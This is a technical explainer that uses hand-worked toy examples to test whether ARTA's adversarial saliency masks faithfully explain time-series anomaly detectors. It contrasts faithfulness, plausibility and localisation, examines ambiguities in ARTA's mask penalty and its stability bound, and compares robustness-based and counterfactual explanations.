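# Whether adversarial saliency masks faithfully explain an anomaly detector

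## Anomaly detectors, annotated windows and saliency masks

An anomaly detector is a model that scores a stretch of data, with higher scores for data that look less like normal operation. Factories, hospitals and data centres run these models on their sensor records and sound an alarm when the score passes a set level. Many recent detectors are neural networks, which output a score without giving a reason for it. A saliency mask is one attempt to supply the reason. It gives each part of the input a weight between 0 and 1 to show which parts matter to the model. To make an adversarial saliency mask, one searches for the parts that change the score most when altered. Hojjati and Armanfard (2026) use such masks to train a detector in *ARTA*, and argue that the masks explain the detector faithfully even where they miss the anomaly that people marked.

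### From sensor readings to an alarm

A time series is a sequence of measurements ordered by time, and it is multivariate when each time step holds several measurements. Sánchez, Reyes and colleagues (2026), in *LSTM VS. Feed-Forward Autoencoders for Unsupervised Fault Detection in Hydraulic Pumps*, studied a typical example, a hydraulic pump with 52 sensor channels recorded every minute for several months, including pressures, oil temperature, motor current and bearing acceleration. An anomaly is a point, or a run of points, with unexpected values. Whether a value is unexpected depends on context. Sørbø and Ruocco (2023), in *Navigating the Metric Maze*, point out that a value can be ordinary for the series as a whole but anomalous given the values just before it.

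Examples of failure are scarce, partly because maintenance crews usually repair or replace a pump long before it breaks down, so detectors are commonly trained on normal data alone. Sánchez and colleagues used about 185,000 minutes of healthy data to train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from that code. One version compressed 51 channels (one of the 52 was empty) into eight numbers. A network trained this way should rebuild healthy data well and faulty data badly. The difference between the input and the rebuilt version, called the reconstruction error, therefore serves as the anomaly score. According to *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025), the vast majority of detectors work this way. The best-known alternative is to forecast the next values and use the forecast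 error as the score.

In an invented example, a pump has one vibration sensor on its bearing, and the healthy level is 2 millimetres per second. In the fourth minute the bearing starts to fail and the vibration jumps to 5. A toy detector has learned from healthy records that vibration changes slowly, so it reconstructs each reading as the average of that reading and its two neighbours. It copies the first and last readings unchanged.

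| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reconstruction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Squared error | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The record's score is the mean of the squared errors, 2/6, or about 0.33. The alarm goes off if the score is above a threshold. Sánchez and colleagues set theirs at a percentile of the errors on healthy training data. Another simple rule, which Sørbø and Ruocco mention, is to use the mean score plus some number of standard deviations. If the threshold here is 0.2, this record sets off the alarm.

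The six squared errors are point-level scores, one for each time step. Their mean, 0.33, is a segment-level score for the whole stretch. Hojjati and Armanfard also allow the maximum, which would give 1 here. A segment-level score doesn't show which minute caused the alarm. Point-level scores narrow it down, but they can also be high outside the fault. Minute 3 has an error of 1, although the bearing was healthy then, because its average included the high reading from minute 4.

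### Annotated windows

Grading a detector requires knowing when the faults happened. An annotated window is the run of time steps that people, or the designers of an experiment, have labelled as anomalous. *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Zhong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) represents the labels as a sequence with one value per time step, 1 during an anomaly and 0 otherwise. For the miniature pump, a maintenance crew that knew what had happened would label minutes 4 to 6 as anomalous.

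Annotators often work from written records. At the real pump, maintenance staff annotated seven faults, the shortest lasting 42 minutes and the longest almost six days. In *Anomaly Detection in Large-Scale Cloud Systems*, Islam, Rakha and colleagues (2024) compiled labels for IBM Cloud's web console from issue tickets, automated test logs and the operations team's chat messages. They set the start of each anomaly 20 minutes before someone reported it, because that was the typical delay between noticing a problem and writing it up. The start of such a window therefore depends on an estimate of how fast people react, and the telemetry may have changed earlier or later.

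Experimenters can time faults more exactly by causing them themselves. In *Detect, Explain, Interpret*, Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues (2026) built 215 records from a cloud storage cluster, each about 18 hours long with a reading every minute. In the anomalous records, they cut off disks, disrupted network connections or killed processes at times they had chosen, so they know exactly when each fault was active. But the storage system spreads a failed node's work over the remaining nodes, so some of these faults barely disturb the data. The annotated window gives the duration of the fault, and the visible effect may be shorter.

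Detectors of this type are normally trained without the labels. Sánchez and colleagues withheld all seven fault intervals until the networks were finished, then used them to count hits and false alarms. The networks flagged more than 99% of the faulty samples, and about 93% of their alerts were genuine. They had learned to rebuild healthy readings, and whatever they respond to in a faulty record is a by-product of that. Their training included no information about where maintenance staff mark the start and end of a fault. A mask that describes a detector correctly could therefore disagree with the annotated window even if the labels contain no mistakes.

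### Masks and baselines

Saliency methods started with image classifiers, where they highlight the pixels that contribute to the classification. *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021) adapted masks to time series. Its mask has the same shape as the input, with one weight for every sensor at every time step, ranging from near 0 for unimportant readings to near 1 for readings that are important to the model's output. Other methods, including Hojjati and Armanfard's, use a single weight per time step and share it across all the sensors. Crabbé and van der Schaar give the example of a mask that marks 90% of the readings, which would hardly make anything easier to interpret, so most searches limit or penalize how much the mask may select.

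To find out whether a reading matters, one can take it away and watch the output. A detector built for six readings needs six readings, however, and something has to fill the gap. The filler is the baseline: the neutral values that go in place of the removed parts. *ShapeX* (2025) lists zero, the mean and random noise as common choices. Crabbé and van der Schaar offer a moving average of the neighbouring readings, and Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues (2026), in *CoLaX*, draw a straight line across the gap to reduce sudden jumps. Most of these methods blend the original with the baseline by the same formula:

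altered reading = weight × original reading + (1 − weight) × baseline

If the reading is 5 and the baseline is 2, a weight of 1 leaves the reading at 5, a weight of 0 replaces it with 2, and a weight of 0.5 gives 3.5.

One can choose the weights in advance, for example by blanking out one minute at a time and noting each change in the score, or use an optimisation procedure to adjust them towards some goal. An adversarial mask is optimised to change the model's score as much as possible within the limit on size. The term "adversarial" comes from research on attacks against models, but here it refers to the search for the worst case, and there need be no attacker. Hojjati and Armanfard have in mind ordinary sensor failures, such as dropouts, spikes and bad calibration.

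### Three questions about one alarm

An engineer who hears the alarm on the miniature pump might first want to know where the fault is in the record. It is in minutes 4 to 6, when the bearing was failing.

She might also ask what made the detector raise the alarm. It was the jump between minutes 3 and 4, since all of the reconstruction error falls on those two minutes. Minutes 5 and 6 are just as faulty but add nothing to the score. Had the vibration been 5 for all six minutes, the detector would have reconstructed the record perfectly, scored it 0 and raised no alarm, even though the bearing was failing.

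Or she might ask which single minute would change the score most if she replaced it with the baseline, the healthy level of 2.

| Minute replaced by 2 | Score afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | 0.33 | none |
| 4 | 0.33 | none |
| 5 | 1.50 | +1.17 |
| 6 | 0.50 | +0.17 |

Replacing minute 4 only moves the jump one minute later, while replacing minute 5 leaves a lone dip between two high readings. The detector reconstructs sharp dips badly, so a worst-case mask limited to one minute would mark minute 5, which had no reconstruction error in the original record.

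The last column shows sensitivity, which is how much the score would change if a given part of the input were different. Sensitivity depends on the replacement value. If the replacement is the mean of the record, 3.5, minutes 2 and 5 tie for the largest effect, each taking the score to about 0.71, even though minute 2 comes before the fault began. Minute 4 accounts for half of the error behind the alarm, yet setting it to 2 doesn't change the score. So even for a detector simple enough to work out by hand, the parts of the input that produced the score can differ from the parts that would change it. An adversarial mask is built to find the parts that would change the score, but people often look at one to learn what produced it.

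### Faithfulness, plausibility and localisation

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two things people want from an explanation. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to humans, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. An explanation can have either without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing account of the reasons, and assumes that this is how the model reached its prediction.

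*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers often measure the plausibility of masks and highlights by their overlap with what human annotators marked. Localisation, a related property, means marking where the real event lies in the data, whatever the model used to detect it. Scoring it requires a second mask that gives the true region, and *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) lists it as a separate evaluation category from faithfulness. On the pump, a mask over minutes 4 to 6 would localise the fault perfectly and look right to the maintenance crew. It would be a poor explanation of this detector, which responds to the jump and ignores the steady high vibration that follows. A mask over minutes 3 and 4 would cover only one of the three minutes in the annotated window, plus one healthy minute, but it would describe what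 raised the alarm much better.

Anyone can check this for the toy detector, because its rule fits in a sentence. A trained network has no such rule to look up, so researchers judge faithfulness by proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation of a complicated model will be faithful in every case, and they prefer to ask how faithful it is, for which models and on which inputs. For an anomaly detector, a workable reading is that an explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately represents the detector's behaviour, though this leaves open which behaviour it should represent.

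Hojjati and Armanfard describe their masks as "model-faithful explanations" of the detector's sensitivity and caution against reading them as precise locations of the anomaly. To assess whether the masks are faithful, we first need to know how the search produces a mask and what a high weight in it means. We then need to specify what the mask is supposed to explain, since we have already seen two candidates with different answers in the pump example. We have to settle that before we can tell what agreement or disagreement with an annotated window could prove. Altering the input and watching the score gives more direct evidence, but such a test favors a mask that was itself chosen by altering inputs. The remaining check is to try the masks on models whose reasoning is known beforehand.

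## How adversarial masks are produced and read

The meaning of an adversarial mask depends on how the search that produced it was set up: what the search is allowed to change, whether it is meant to raise or lower the detector's score, and how heavily it penalizes larger masks. ARTA is one such setup, derived from earlier work on images.

### From one mask per image to a trained generator

In 2017 Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi explained single decisions of an image classifier by fitting a mask to each image, a method known as meaningful perturbation. An optimiser alters the pixels according to the current mask, measures the effect on the classifier's output, adjusts the mask's weights and repeats. A penalty on the sum of the weights, multiplied by a constant λ, keeps the mask small. Crabbé and van der Schaar report that the mask changes with λ in a way that makes masks from different settings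 hard to compare. In 2019 Fong and colleagues replaced the penalty with a fixed area and called the results extremal masks. If the user chooses a tenth of the image, for example, the optimiser pushes the largest tenth of the weights towards 1 and the rest towards 0.

Dynamask, which Crabbé and van der Schaar published in 2021, applied the fixed-area constraint to time series. It searches for a small set of readings that keeps the model's output almost unchanged when baseline values replace the rest. A high weight therefore means that the search kept a reading because the output depended on it.

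ARTA differs from these methods in two ways. It optimizes masks to change the output, whereas Dynamask optimizes them to preserve it. ARTA also trains a second neural network, the mask generator, to output a mask in one pass instead of running a new search for each input.

### ARTA step by step

The detector in ARTA is an autoencoder that takes in a window of 100 time steps. The detector and the generator are both LSTMs, networks that process a sequence one step at a time. For each window X, the generator outputs a mask M of 100 weights, one per time step. All the sensors share these weights, so the mask can single out time steps but not individual sensors. Hojjati and Armanfard chose this design to keep the generator from simply suppressing whole sensors.

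The mask blends the window with a baseline B by the usual formula:

X′ = X × M + (1 − M) × B

Here B is a flat line for each sensor, drawn at that sensor's mean over the window. The detector scores the altered window X′, and each network adjusts its own parameters to reduce its own loss:

generator's loss = −A(X′) + λ × |M|

detector's loss = A(X) + γ × A(X′)

A is the anomaly score and |M| is the sum of the mask's weights. The minus sign makes the generator's loss fall when the altered window scores higher, while the λ term makes it rise as the weights grow. The detector's loss falls when it gives low scores to the clean and altered windows. Hojjati and Armanfard set λ to 0.01 and γ to 0.1, so the altered window counts a tenth as much as the clean one in the detector's loss.

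All the training windows come from normal operation. The detector first trains alone on clean windows for ten passes through the data, because a generator facing an untrained detector could exploit trivial weaknesses. Training then continues for a hundred passes, updating the generator and then the detector on each small batch of windows.

After training, the detector scores new windows by itself, and anyone who wants an explanation runs the generator separately. The mask is therefore an outside account of the detector. It plays no part in the calculation that triggers an alarm, so a bad mask would not change any alarms.

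### Does a high weight mark what stays or what goes?

In the blending formula, a mask weight of 1 keeps the original reading and a weight of 0 replaces it with the mean. The λ term penalizes high weights, so it favors sparse masks that replace nearly the whole window. The text instead describes a generator that finds the "minimal temporal regions" where a perturbation disturbs the score most, which would require a penalty on the part replaced, 1 − M.

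The difference is large enough to see on the miniature pump. Take the record's mean, 3.5, as the baseline, set λ to 0.2 and try all 64 ways of keeping or replacing the six minutes. (For this detector, weights between 0 and 1 never do better than the best all-or-nothing mask.) Each version of the penalty then has one best mask:

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
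| Original record | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.33 |
| Best mask, penalty on what stays | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.83 |
| Best mask, penalty on what goes | 2 | 3.5 | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 5 | 1.08 |

With the penalty as printed, the search keeps minutes 3 and 4, the two sides of the jump, and flattens the rest. With the penalty on the replaced part, it replaces minutes 2 and 5 and leaves the rest unchanged. The two pairs have no minute in common, although both searches use the same detector, baseline and λ.

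Both readings have support in the paper. In their appendix on λ, Hojjati and Armanfard write that a very small value lets the generator corrupt the entire signal and that a very large one leaves it little freedom to choose which time steps to perturb. That fits a penalty on perturbation. Under the printed equations, however, a very large λ would drive every weight to 0 and turn the whole window into a flat line, which happens on the pump once λ passes about 0.42. Another appendix describes the mask as indicating "which temporal positions should be preserved", and the printed algorithm repeats both the blending formula and the penalty on M. The current version of the paper has "sparsity-constrained perturbations" in its title but uses the same equations, and it has no link to code that would settle the matter.

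The accuracy figures also don't show whether the paper's prose or its printed equations are correct. On a scale where 1 is perfect, ARTA averages 0.40 over ten datasets at λ = 0.01 and 0.24 at λ = 10,000. The same detector trained without a generator averages about 0.23. The last two scores are close, as one would expect if a huge penalty left the training windows unaltered, which the prose implies. But the printed equations could give a similar score, because a generator that always produced a flat line would also teach the detector very little.

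The equations and the algorithm also define the score differently. In the equations, the generator raises A(X′), which for an autoencoder is the difference between the altered window and the detector's reconstruction of it. The algorithm compares that reconstruction with the original window, which measures how badly the detector fills in what the mask removed. For the toy detector, erasing everything produces the largest error of this kind, a mean squared error of 2.25, because every reconstructed reading is then off by 1.5. The printed penalty also favours erasing everything, so nothing would limit how much the mask erases. Hojjati and Armanfard's published masks are selective, so the code that produced them probably differs from the printed algorithm, perhaps in the direction of the penalty.

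The penalty may be left over from older methods. When a search tries to preserve the output, penalizing what stays makes sense because it finds the smallest part of the input that the model needs. ARTA reverses the aim of the search, so on the prose reading the penalty should have moved to what is removed.

The published example figures colour the thresholded mask red, which means something different under each reading. If red marks the parts of the signal that were kept, those moments are enough to make the window look anomalous when everything around them is flat. If red marks the parts that were removed, those are the moments where losing the signal would raise the score most. The red regions mostly fall on sharp transitions, but this doesn't clearly favour the first reading, because in the pump example both masks lie within a minute of the jump, and a thicker line in a longer record would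 hide the difference. From the figures, a reader can safely conclude little more than that the detector's score responds to this kind of editing around the red regions.

### The stability bound

Hojjati and Armanfard also prove a theorem about noise, which could look like support for the masks. It assumes that the detector has a Lipschitz constant L, meaning that its score never changes by more than L times the total change in its input. To keep L under control, they use spectral normalisation, a technique that caps how much each layer of a network can amplify its input. Now let noise shift every reading by at most ε, and hold the mask fixed. The score of the masked window then changes by at most

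L × ε × |M|

Replacing a reading removes its noise, and keeping half of a reading halves its noise. The total noise that reaches the detector is therefore at most ε times the sum of the weights, where L accounts for the number of sensors.

The theorem holds for any mask, including one drawn at random. Masks on the pump that keep minutes 3 and 4, 1 and 2, or 2 and 5 all have size 2, so they get the same bound of 2Lε. The bound therefore doesn't show how well a mask describes the detector. A smaller mask gets a tighter bound only because more of the record has been replaced by a flat line. The bound for an empty mask is zero because the detector receives none of the original readings.

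In use, the detector scores unmasked windows, so every weight is 1. For ARTA's 100 time steps, the bound is then 100Lε, which only restates the assumption about L. The proof also treats the baseline as fixed, but ARTA calculates it from the window. If noise raises every reading by ε, the window's mean also rises by ε, so the whole masked window shifts by ε however small the mask is.

A companion result shows that the scores for any two masks of size k or less differ by at most 2Lk times the largest gap between a reading and its baseline. Hojjati and Armanfard take this to mean that sparse masks prevent large corruptions. By their own formula, though, windows with small masks resemble one another because they are all close to the baseline, and they may all be far from the original record. So the theorems describe a detector's stability on edited inputs. The bound would be the same whether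 or not the mask had picked out the moments that matter to the detector.

### Sensitivity after training

ARTA's training limits what its masks can show about a real alarm. The generator is trained only on normal windows, where it learns to make unremarkable data look anomalous. Its training never includes a window in which a fault has already raised the score, so the mask it produces for such a window is an extrapolation. That mask may be a good one, but nothing in the training checks that it comes close to the worst case for that window.

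The network's architecture also limits which masks it can produce. The generator summarises the window in 64 numbers, then computes all 100 weights from them with a single linear layer and a function that squeezes each weight into the range from 0 to 1, so it cannot produce every possible combination of weights. A fresh search on the window has no such restriction, but it takes more computation and can get stuck at a mediocre mask. For the pump, one can try all 64 masks, but 100 time steps allow about 10^30 all-or-nothing masks, so any method has to approximate.

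The other limit comes from the detector, which was trained over a hundred passes through the data to give low scores to the generator's altered windows. Where that training succeeds, editing those moments no longer raises the score much, so the generator has to edit others. The final masks show the sensitivity that remains after this training. An ordinary autoencoder trained on data from the same pump might react most strongly at moments that ARTA's detector has learned to score low, so a mask from ARTA describes ARTA's detector and can't be used to explain another one.

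The aim of the training also conflicts somewhat with the use of the masks. Hojjati and Armanfard want the detector to rely on patterns spread over many time steps, so that a glitch in a few steps does little harm. If the training achieves this, a mask limited to a few time steps will leave out most of what the detector relies on. It will still show where the detector is weakest, which may be what an engineer worried about sensor failures wants to know.

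Research on image classifiers gives another reason not to read too much into a small, tidy mask. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) studies saliency maps made from gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes with a slight change in each pixel. Researchers had noticed that these maps look noisy for ordinary classifiers but concentrate on few pixels for classifiers trained against attacks. A linear model shows why this might happen. If the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, an attacker who can shift each input by up to ε can move the output by up to ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Training against the attack penalises that sum, which is known to drive many weights to exactly zero. The gradient of a linear model is its list of weights, so the saliency map becomes sparse.

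Lunk and colleagues prove a related result for networks with one hidden layer, in the limit of many neurons, plenty of data and ever weaker attacks. Their experiments with larger classifiers also found smaller and sparser gradients after adversarial training. The theorem doesn't apply directly to ARTA, which replaces whole moments rather than changing every pixel slightly, and whose detector isn't a classifier. Still, it suggests that ARTA's masks may be compact partly because of how the detector was trained. Such masks could be accurate, but their compactness would be poor evidence that the detector had always judged a record by a few decisive moments.

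### The smallest change that flips the alarm

Every search described so far needs a baseline. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, try to do without one. They object that replacing a feature with a fixed value favours features that differ a lot from that value. If the baseline for an image is black, blacking out a black dog changes nothing, so the dog gets no credit for the classifier's decision. They prove that a feature equal to its baseline can never affect a score based on removal, however important it is to the model.

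In the pump example, minute 3 accounts for half of the reconstruction error behind the alarm. Its reading is already at the healthy level of 2, so replacing it with that baseline changes nothing, and the mask doesn't show minute 3's contribution.

Hsieh and colleagues ask instead how small a change is enough to alter the model's decision. They pick a set of features S, allow changes only within S, and look for the smallest change that makes the classifier give a different answer. The size of that change is Robustness-S. In their experiments they measure it as ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Two criteria follow for a set of features that an explanation has marked as relevant:

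- Changing only the marked features, a small change should be enough to flip the decision. Robustness-S for the marked set should be low.
- Holding the marked features fixed, it should take a large change in the others to flip the decision. Robustness-S for the unmarked set should be high.

An anomaly detector outputs a score, but its alarm is a decision with two outcomes, so the definition carries over. To silence the pump's alarm, one has to bring the score down from 0.33 to the threshold of 0.2. The two masks from the λ example do very differently on this test:

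| Marked minutes | Smallest change within them that silences the alarm | Smallest change outside them that silences it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 0.32 | 1.65 |
| 2 and 5 | impossible | 0.32 |

Raising minute 3 by 0.23 and lowering minute 4 by the same amount softens the jump enough to stop the alarm. If those two minutes are left unchanged, all four of the others have to move by 0.8 or more. Replacing minutes 2 and 5 with the mean gave the highest anomaly score, but changing only those two minutes can't stop the alarm.

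Hsieh and colleagues use a greedy search to find a good set. It starts with nothing marked, tries each feature in turn, adds the one that most improves the chosen criterion, and repeats until the set reaches its size limit. When the search minimizes Robustness-S for the pump, minutes 3 and 4 tie for first, because a change of 0.48 in either is enough to silence the alarm. The search adds one of them and then the other, which lowers the required change to 0.32.

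A greedy search can miss features that only work together. Changing minute 1 or minute 2 alone cannot silence the pump's alarm, but lowering them together by about 3.0 and 1.75 does. Hsieh and colleagues developed Greedy-AS, a variant that estimates how much each unchosen feature contributes on average when added to a random group of other unchosen features. At each step it samples 5,000 groups, measures the criterion for each, and fits a linear regression whose coefficients rank the features. On handwritten digits this roughly halved the measure for the marked set, from 172 to 83, where lower is better, and raised the measure for the unmarked set from 84 to 98. These figures are areas under a curve, taken over marked sets of increasing size. Greedy-AS also beat the eight other methods in the comparison on both criteria, which is expected because it was designed to optimise them.

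Finding the exact smallest change is intractable for a modern neural network, so Hsieh and colleagues estimate it with projected gradient descent. This attack repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that most weakens the current decision and cancels any change outside the permitted set. A smaller successful change may still exist, so the result is an upper bound. For the marked set, this estimate is conservative, since any error means the true value is lower and therefore better. For the unmarked set, a lower value is worse, and a weak attack can make those features look harmless by missing a change that a stronger one would find.

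This reduces the bias of the baseline because no special value makes a reading invisible any more. In the pump example, minute 3 shows up as important straight away. Hsieh and colleagues found that the ranking of rival methods on removal tests shifted greatly with the replacement value, while Greedy-AS stayed fairly stable. But choosing a distance brings in its own assumptions. On the real pump, which has 52 channels, a change of one degree and a change of one bar count as equal until someone decides how to scale them. A small distance also doesn't guarantee a record that could occur. Lowering minute 1 of the toy record by 3.0 gives a vibration of −1, which no sensor could report.

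A deeper worry is that neural networks are often sensitive to small changes that mean nothing to a person. SHAP is a popular method that divides a model's output among its input features. It scored best on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, when the test removed the marked pixels, and Hsieh and colleagues suspect that it did so by finding these meaningless sensitivities. The same worry applies to their own method, which searches for the features most open to attack. They respond mainly with example pictures in which the marked regions look sensible. But an explanation meant to describe the model faithfully should include even sensitivities that look implausible, because they are part of how the model behaves.

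### What to record with a mask

After surveying methods that divide a model's output among its inputs, Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that none is free of assumptions. They want researchers to report the assumptions along with the picture. Most masks don't divide up the output in this way, but the advice suits them just as well. On the pump, with a limit of one minute, the same detector and the same record give these results:

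| Operation | Aim | Baseline | Minute marked | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace one minute | raise the score | 3.5 | 2 or 5 | 0.71 |
| Replace one minute | raise the score | 2 | 5 | 1.50 |
| Replace one minute | lower the score | 3.5 | 3 or 4 | 0.08 |
| Replace one minute | lower the score | 2 | none | 0.33 |
| Keep one minute | highest score | 3.5 | 3 or 4 | 0.25 |
| Keep one minute | highest score | 2 | 4 | 1.00 |

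Every minute from 2 to 5 appears somewhere in the table. A reader who sees only a coloured strip over minute 5 can't tell which search produced it. The record should therefore state whether a high weight means a minute was kept or replaced, whether the search raised or lowered the score, and what baseline values filled the replaced minutes. For a search in the style of Hsieh and colleagues, it should give the distance and the alarm threshold instead of the baseline.

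The value of λ alone does not determine how strict the size limit is, because its effect depends on the scale of the detector's errors. If the pump's vibration were recorded in centimetres per second instead of millimetres, every squared error would be 100 times smaller while the mask's weights stayed the same, and under the printed penalty, λ = 0.2 would now blank out the whole record. In ARTA, λ = 0.01 means that keeping all 100 time steps adds a penalty of 1, which may be large or small relative to the detector's usual errors. A fixed limit on area avoids this problem, because "at most 10% of the time steps" means the same for any detector. Where a method uses a penalty instead, it is more useful to report the share of the window that the mask finally marked and the cut-off that turned weights into coloured regions.

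Last, it matters whether a generator or a fresh search produced the mask. For a fresh search, the number of steps and the starting point are worth noting, since a different start may lead to a different mask. For a generator, readers need to know its training data and the detector it was trained against. ARTA's generator and detector change together during training, so a generator saved halfway through would produce masks suited to an earlier version of the detector.

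## Stating what the mask is supposed to explain

Hojjati and Armanfard write that their masks explain the detector's sensitivity, that the highlighted regions are "most influential for the detector's decision", and that the masks give insight into "where and why the detector reacts strongly". These are different claims, and one can be true of a mask while another is false.

### Four claims about one alarm

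Let A be the anomaly score and x the record. Write x∖S for the record after the steps in S have been replaced by the baseline, and x[S] for the record in which only the steps in S keep their readings. "This mask explains the decision" can then mean at least four things:

| Claim about the marked steps S | Formula |
|---|---|
| Altering them would raise the score most | S maximises A(x∖S) − A(x) among sets of at most k steps |
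| Removing them would lower the score | S is the smallest set with A(x∖S) < A(x) |
| They are enough for the score by themselves | S is the smallest set with A(x[S]) ≥ A(x) |
| The event lies here | S = W, the steps during which the event took place |

Someone hardening a detector against sensor failures needs to know which changes to the input raise the score most. If one dropped reading can double the score, the detector will give false alarms whenever that sensor cuts out, and the mask shows where to add protection.

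An operator asking why the alarm rang needs a verdict and a reason she can check, according to *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (2026). The verdict is whether the process changed, the instrument is failing or something corrupted the value on its way. A mask gives no verdict, but it might supply the reason by marking either the readings without which the score would fall or a few readings that are enough to trigger the alarm. In both cases it often makes sense to replace A(x) in the formula with the alarm threshold, since the operator cares more about the alarm than the exact score.

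Sulem, Donini and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Counterfactual Explanations for Anomaly Detection in Time Series*, suggest that users want to know what they could change to avoid the anomaly in future, and how sensitive the model is to it. They call saliency a weak form of explanation for anomalies, because it mostly reports that the anomalous stretch is salient. They prefer counterfactuals, which are altered records that the detector would accept as normal. A common way to find one is to minimise

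λ × (new score − desired score)² + distance from the original record

A counterfactual gives new values as well as positions, so the operator can see what the detector would have accepted.

The engineer looking for the fault wants its location. The location formula doesn't contain A, so replacing the plant's detector wouldn't change the answer, but the formula still requires a definition of the event. In their storage-cluster data, Stanzione and colleagues label individual measurements as anomalous only if they belong to the component that the experimenters attacked, although a failed server disturbs measurements across the whole cluster. Those labels suit an engineer who wants the cause, but someone tracing the damage would need labels that cover many more measurements.

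For the other three claims, A has to be the anomaly score, not another output of the model. *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (2023) makes this point about models that predict a value y from an input x and treat a large gap between the prediction and the actual y as an anomaly. Popular explanation methods, including Shapley values, explain changes in the prediction, and the explanations they produce don't depend on y. An engineer could therefore get a correct explanation of the prediction and still learn nothing about why the actual value differed from it. ARTA avoids this problem because its generator works on the anomaly score.

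Image researchers separated the second and third rows of the table early on. Fong and Vedaldi's *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) defines a "deletion game", which looks for the smallest region whose removal makes a class score drop, and a "preservation game", which looks for the smallest region that retains it. If m holds the weights of the pixels to keep, the two searches minimise

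deletion: λ × |1 − m| + class score of the altered image

preservation: λ × |m| − class score of the altered image

The loss equation in ARTA is that of the preservation game, with an anomaly score in place of the class score. However, ARTA's text describes a small alteration that raises the score, which fits neither the preservation game nor the deletion game.

### Eight steps worked through

A detector even simpler than the pump's makes it possible to check every answer by counting. The record has eight steps:

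| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The annotated window is steps 3 to 6, and the baseline is 0. The score is the sum of the squared differences between successive readings. The record changes by 3 on entering the window and again on leaving it, so the score is 3² + 3² = 18.

Steps 1, 2, 7 and 8 already equal the baseline, so replacing them changes nothing. A mask can keep or replace each of the other four steps, which gives 16 versions of the record. Every unbroken block of 3s has a jump at each end, and each jump adds 9 to the score, which is therefore 18 times the number of blocks.

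| Steps kept | Blocks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Any one step, any unbroken run, or all four | 1 | 18 |
| 3 and 5; 3 and 6; 4 and 6; 3, 4 and 6; 3, 5 and 6 | 2 | 36 |

Four steps can contain at most two separate blocks, so the maximum score is 36. Weights between 0 and 1 can't exceed it, because the score is a convex function of the weights and therefore reaches its maximum where every weight is 0 or 1.

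Replacing step 4 or step 5 raises the score most with the fewest replacements. Either replacement opens a gap in the window and doubles the score to 36. If the size limit applies to the steps that are kept, as in ARTA's printed loss, the best masks keep two non-adjacent steps (3 and 5, 3 and 6, or 4 and 6) and also score 36.

Lowering the score, however, requires removing the whole window, which takes it to 0. If even one step of the window remains, there is still a block with two edges, and the score is at least 18. For the same reason, any single step from 3 to 6 is enough to produce the full score of 18.

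The event lies in steps 3 to 6. These happen to be the same steps whose removal lowers the score, but the two answers are based on different things. If the annotators had started the window at step 2 because they knew the fault began slightly before the readings moved, the location would change but the other answers would not.

Trained detectors show a similar split. *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (2026) compares six explanation methods on two autoencoders that detect abnormal sounds. One test measures localisation with an F-score, which is 1 when the marked region matches the true one exactly. The other replaces the marked region with the autoencoder's own reconstruction and measures how far the error falls. For one autoencoder, a saliency map localised best of all, with an F-score of 0.63, but the error map did best on the replacement test. The choice between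 these two maps depends on whether the map is meant to show where the abnormal sound is or which region contributes most to the autoencoder's error.

### Ties, redundancy and impossible scores

In the example, one step alone is enough to produce the score, but the score drops only if all four are removed. This happens whenever the evidence is redundant. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) shows the same thing in a photograph of seals. The smallest region that is enough for the classifier contains little more than parts of one seal's face with its whiskers, and gives over 90% confidence. The smallest region whose removal stops the classifier from recognizing the seals is much larger, because it has to cover all the evidence of them.

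*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) treats a set of features that is enough for a decision as an answer to "Why?", and a set that one could change to get another decision as an answer to "Why not?". It proves that each minimal answer to one question is a minimal set that shares at least one member with every minimal answer to the other. In the example, steps 3, 4, 5 and 6 are each a minimal sufficient set, so the only set that overlaps all of them is the whole window. The theorem concerns guarantees over all possible values of the other features, while the example fixes a single baseline, but the counting works the same way.

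The answer depends on the baseline, the value that replaces a reading. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) points out that changing a necessary set flips a decision only if the set is altered "properly", since some new values may leave the decision unchanged. Replacing step 3 with 0 leaves the score at 18, because the jump simply moves one step later. Replacing it with 1.5, the mean of the record, splits one jump of 3 into two jumps of 1.5 and lowers the score to 13.5. So "the whole window" is the right answer only when the baseline is 0.

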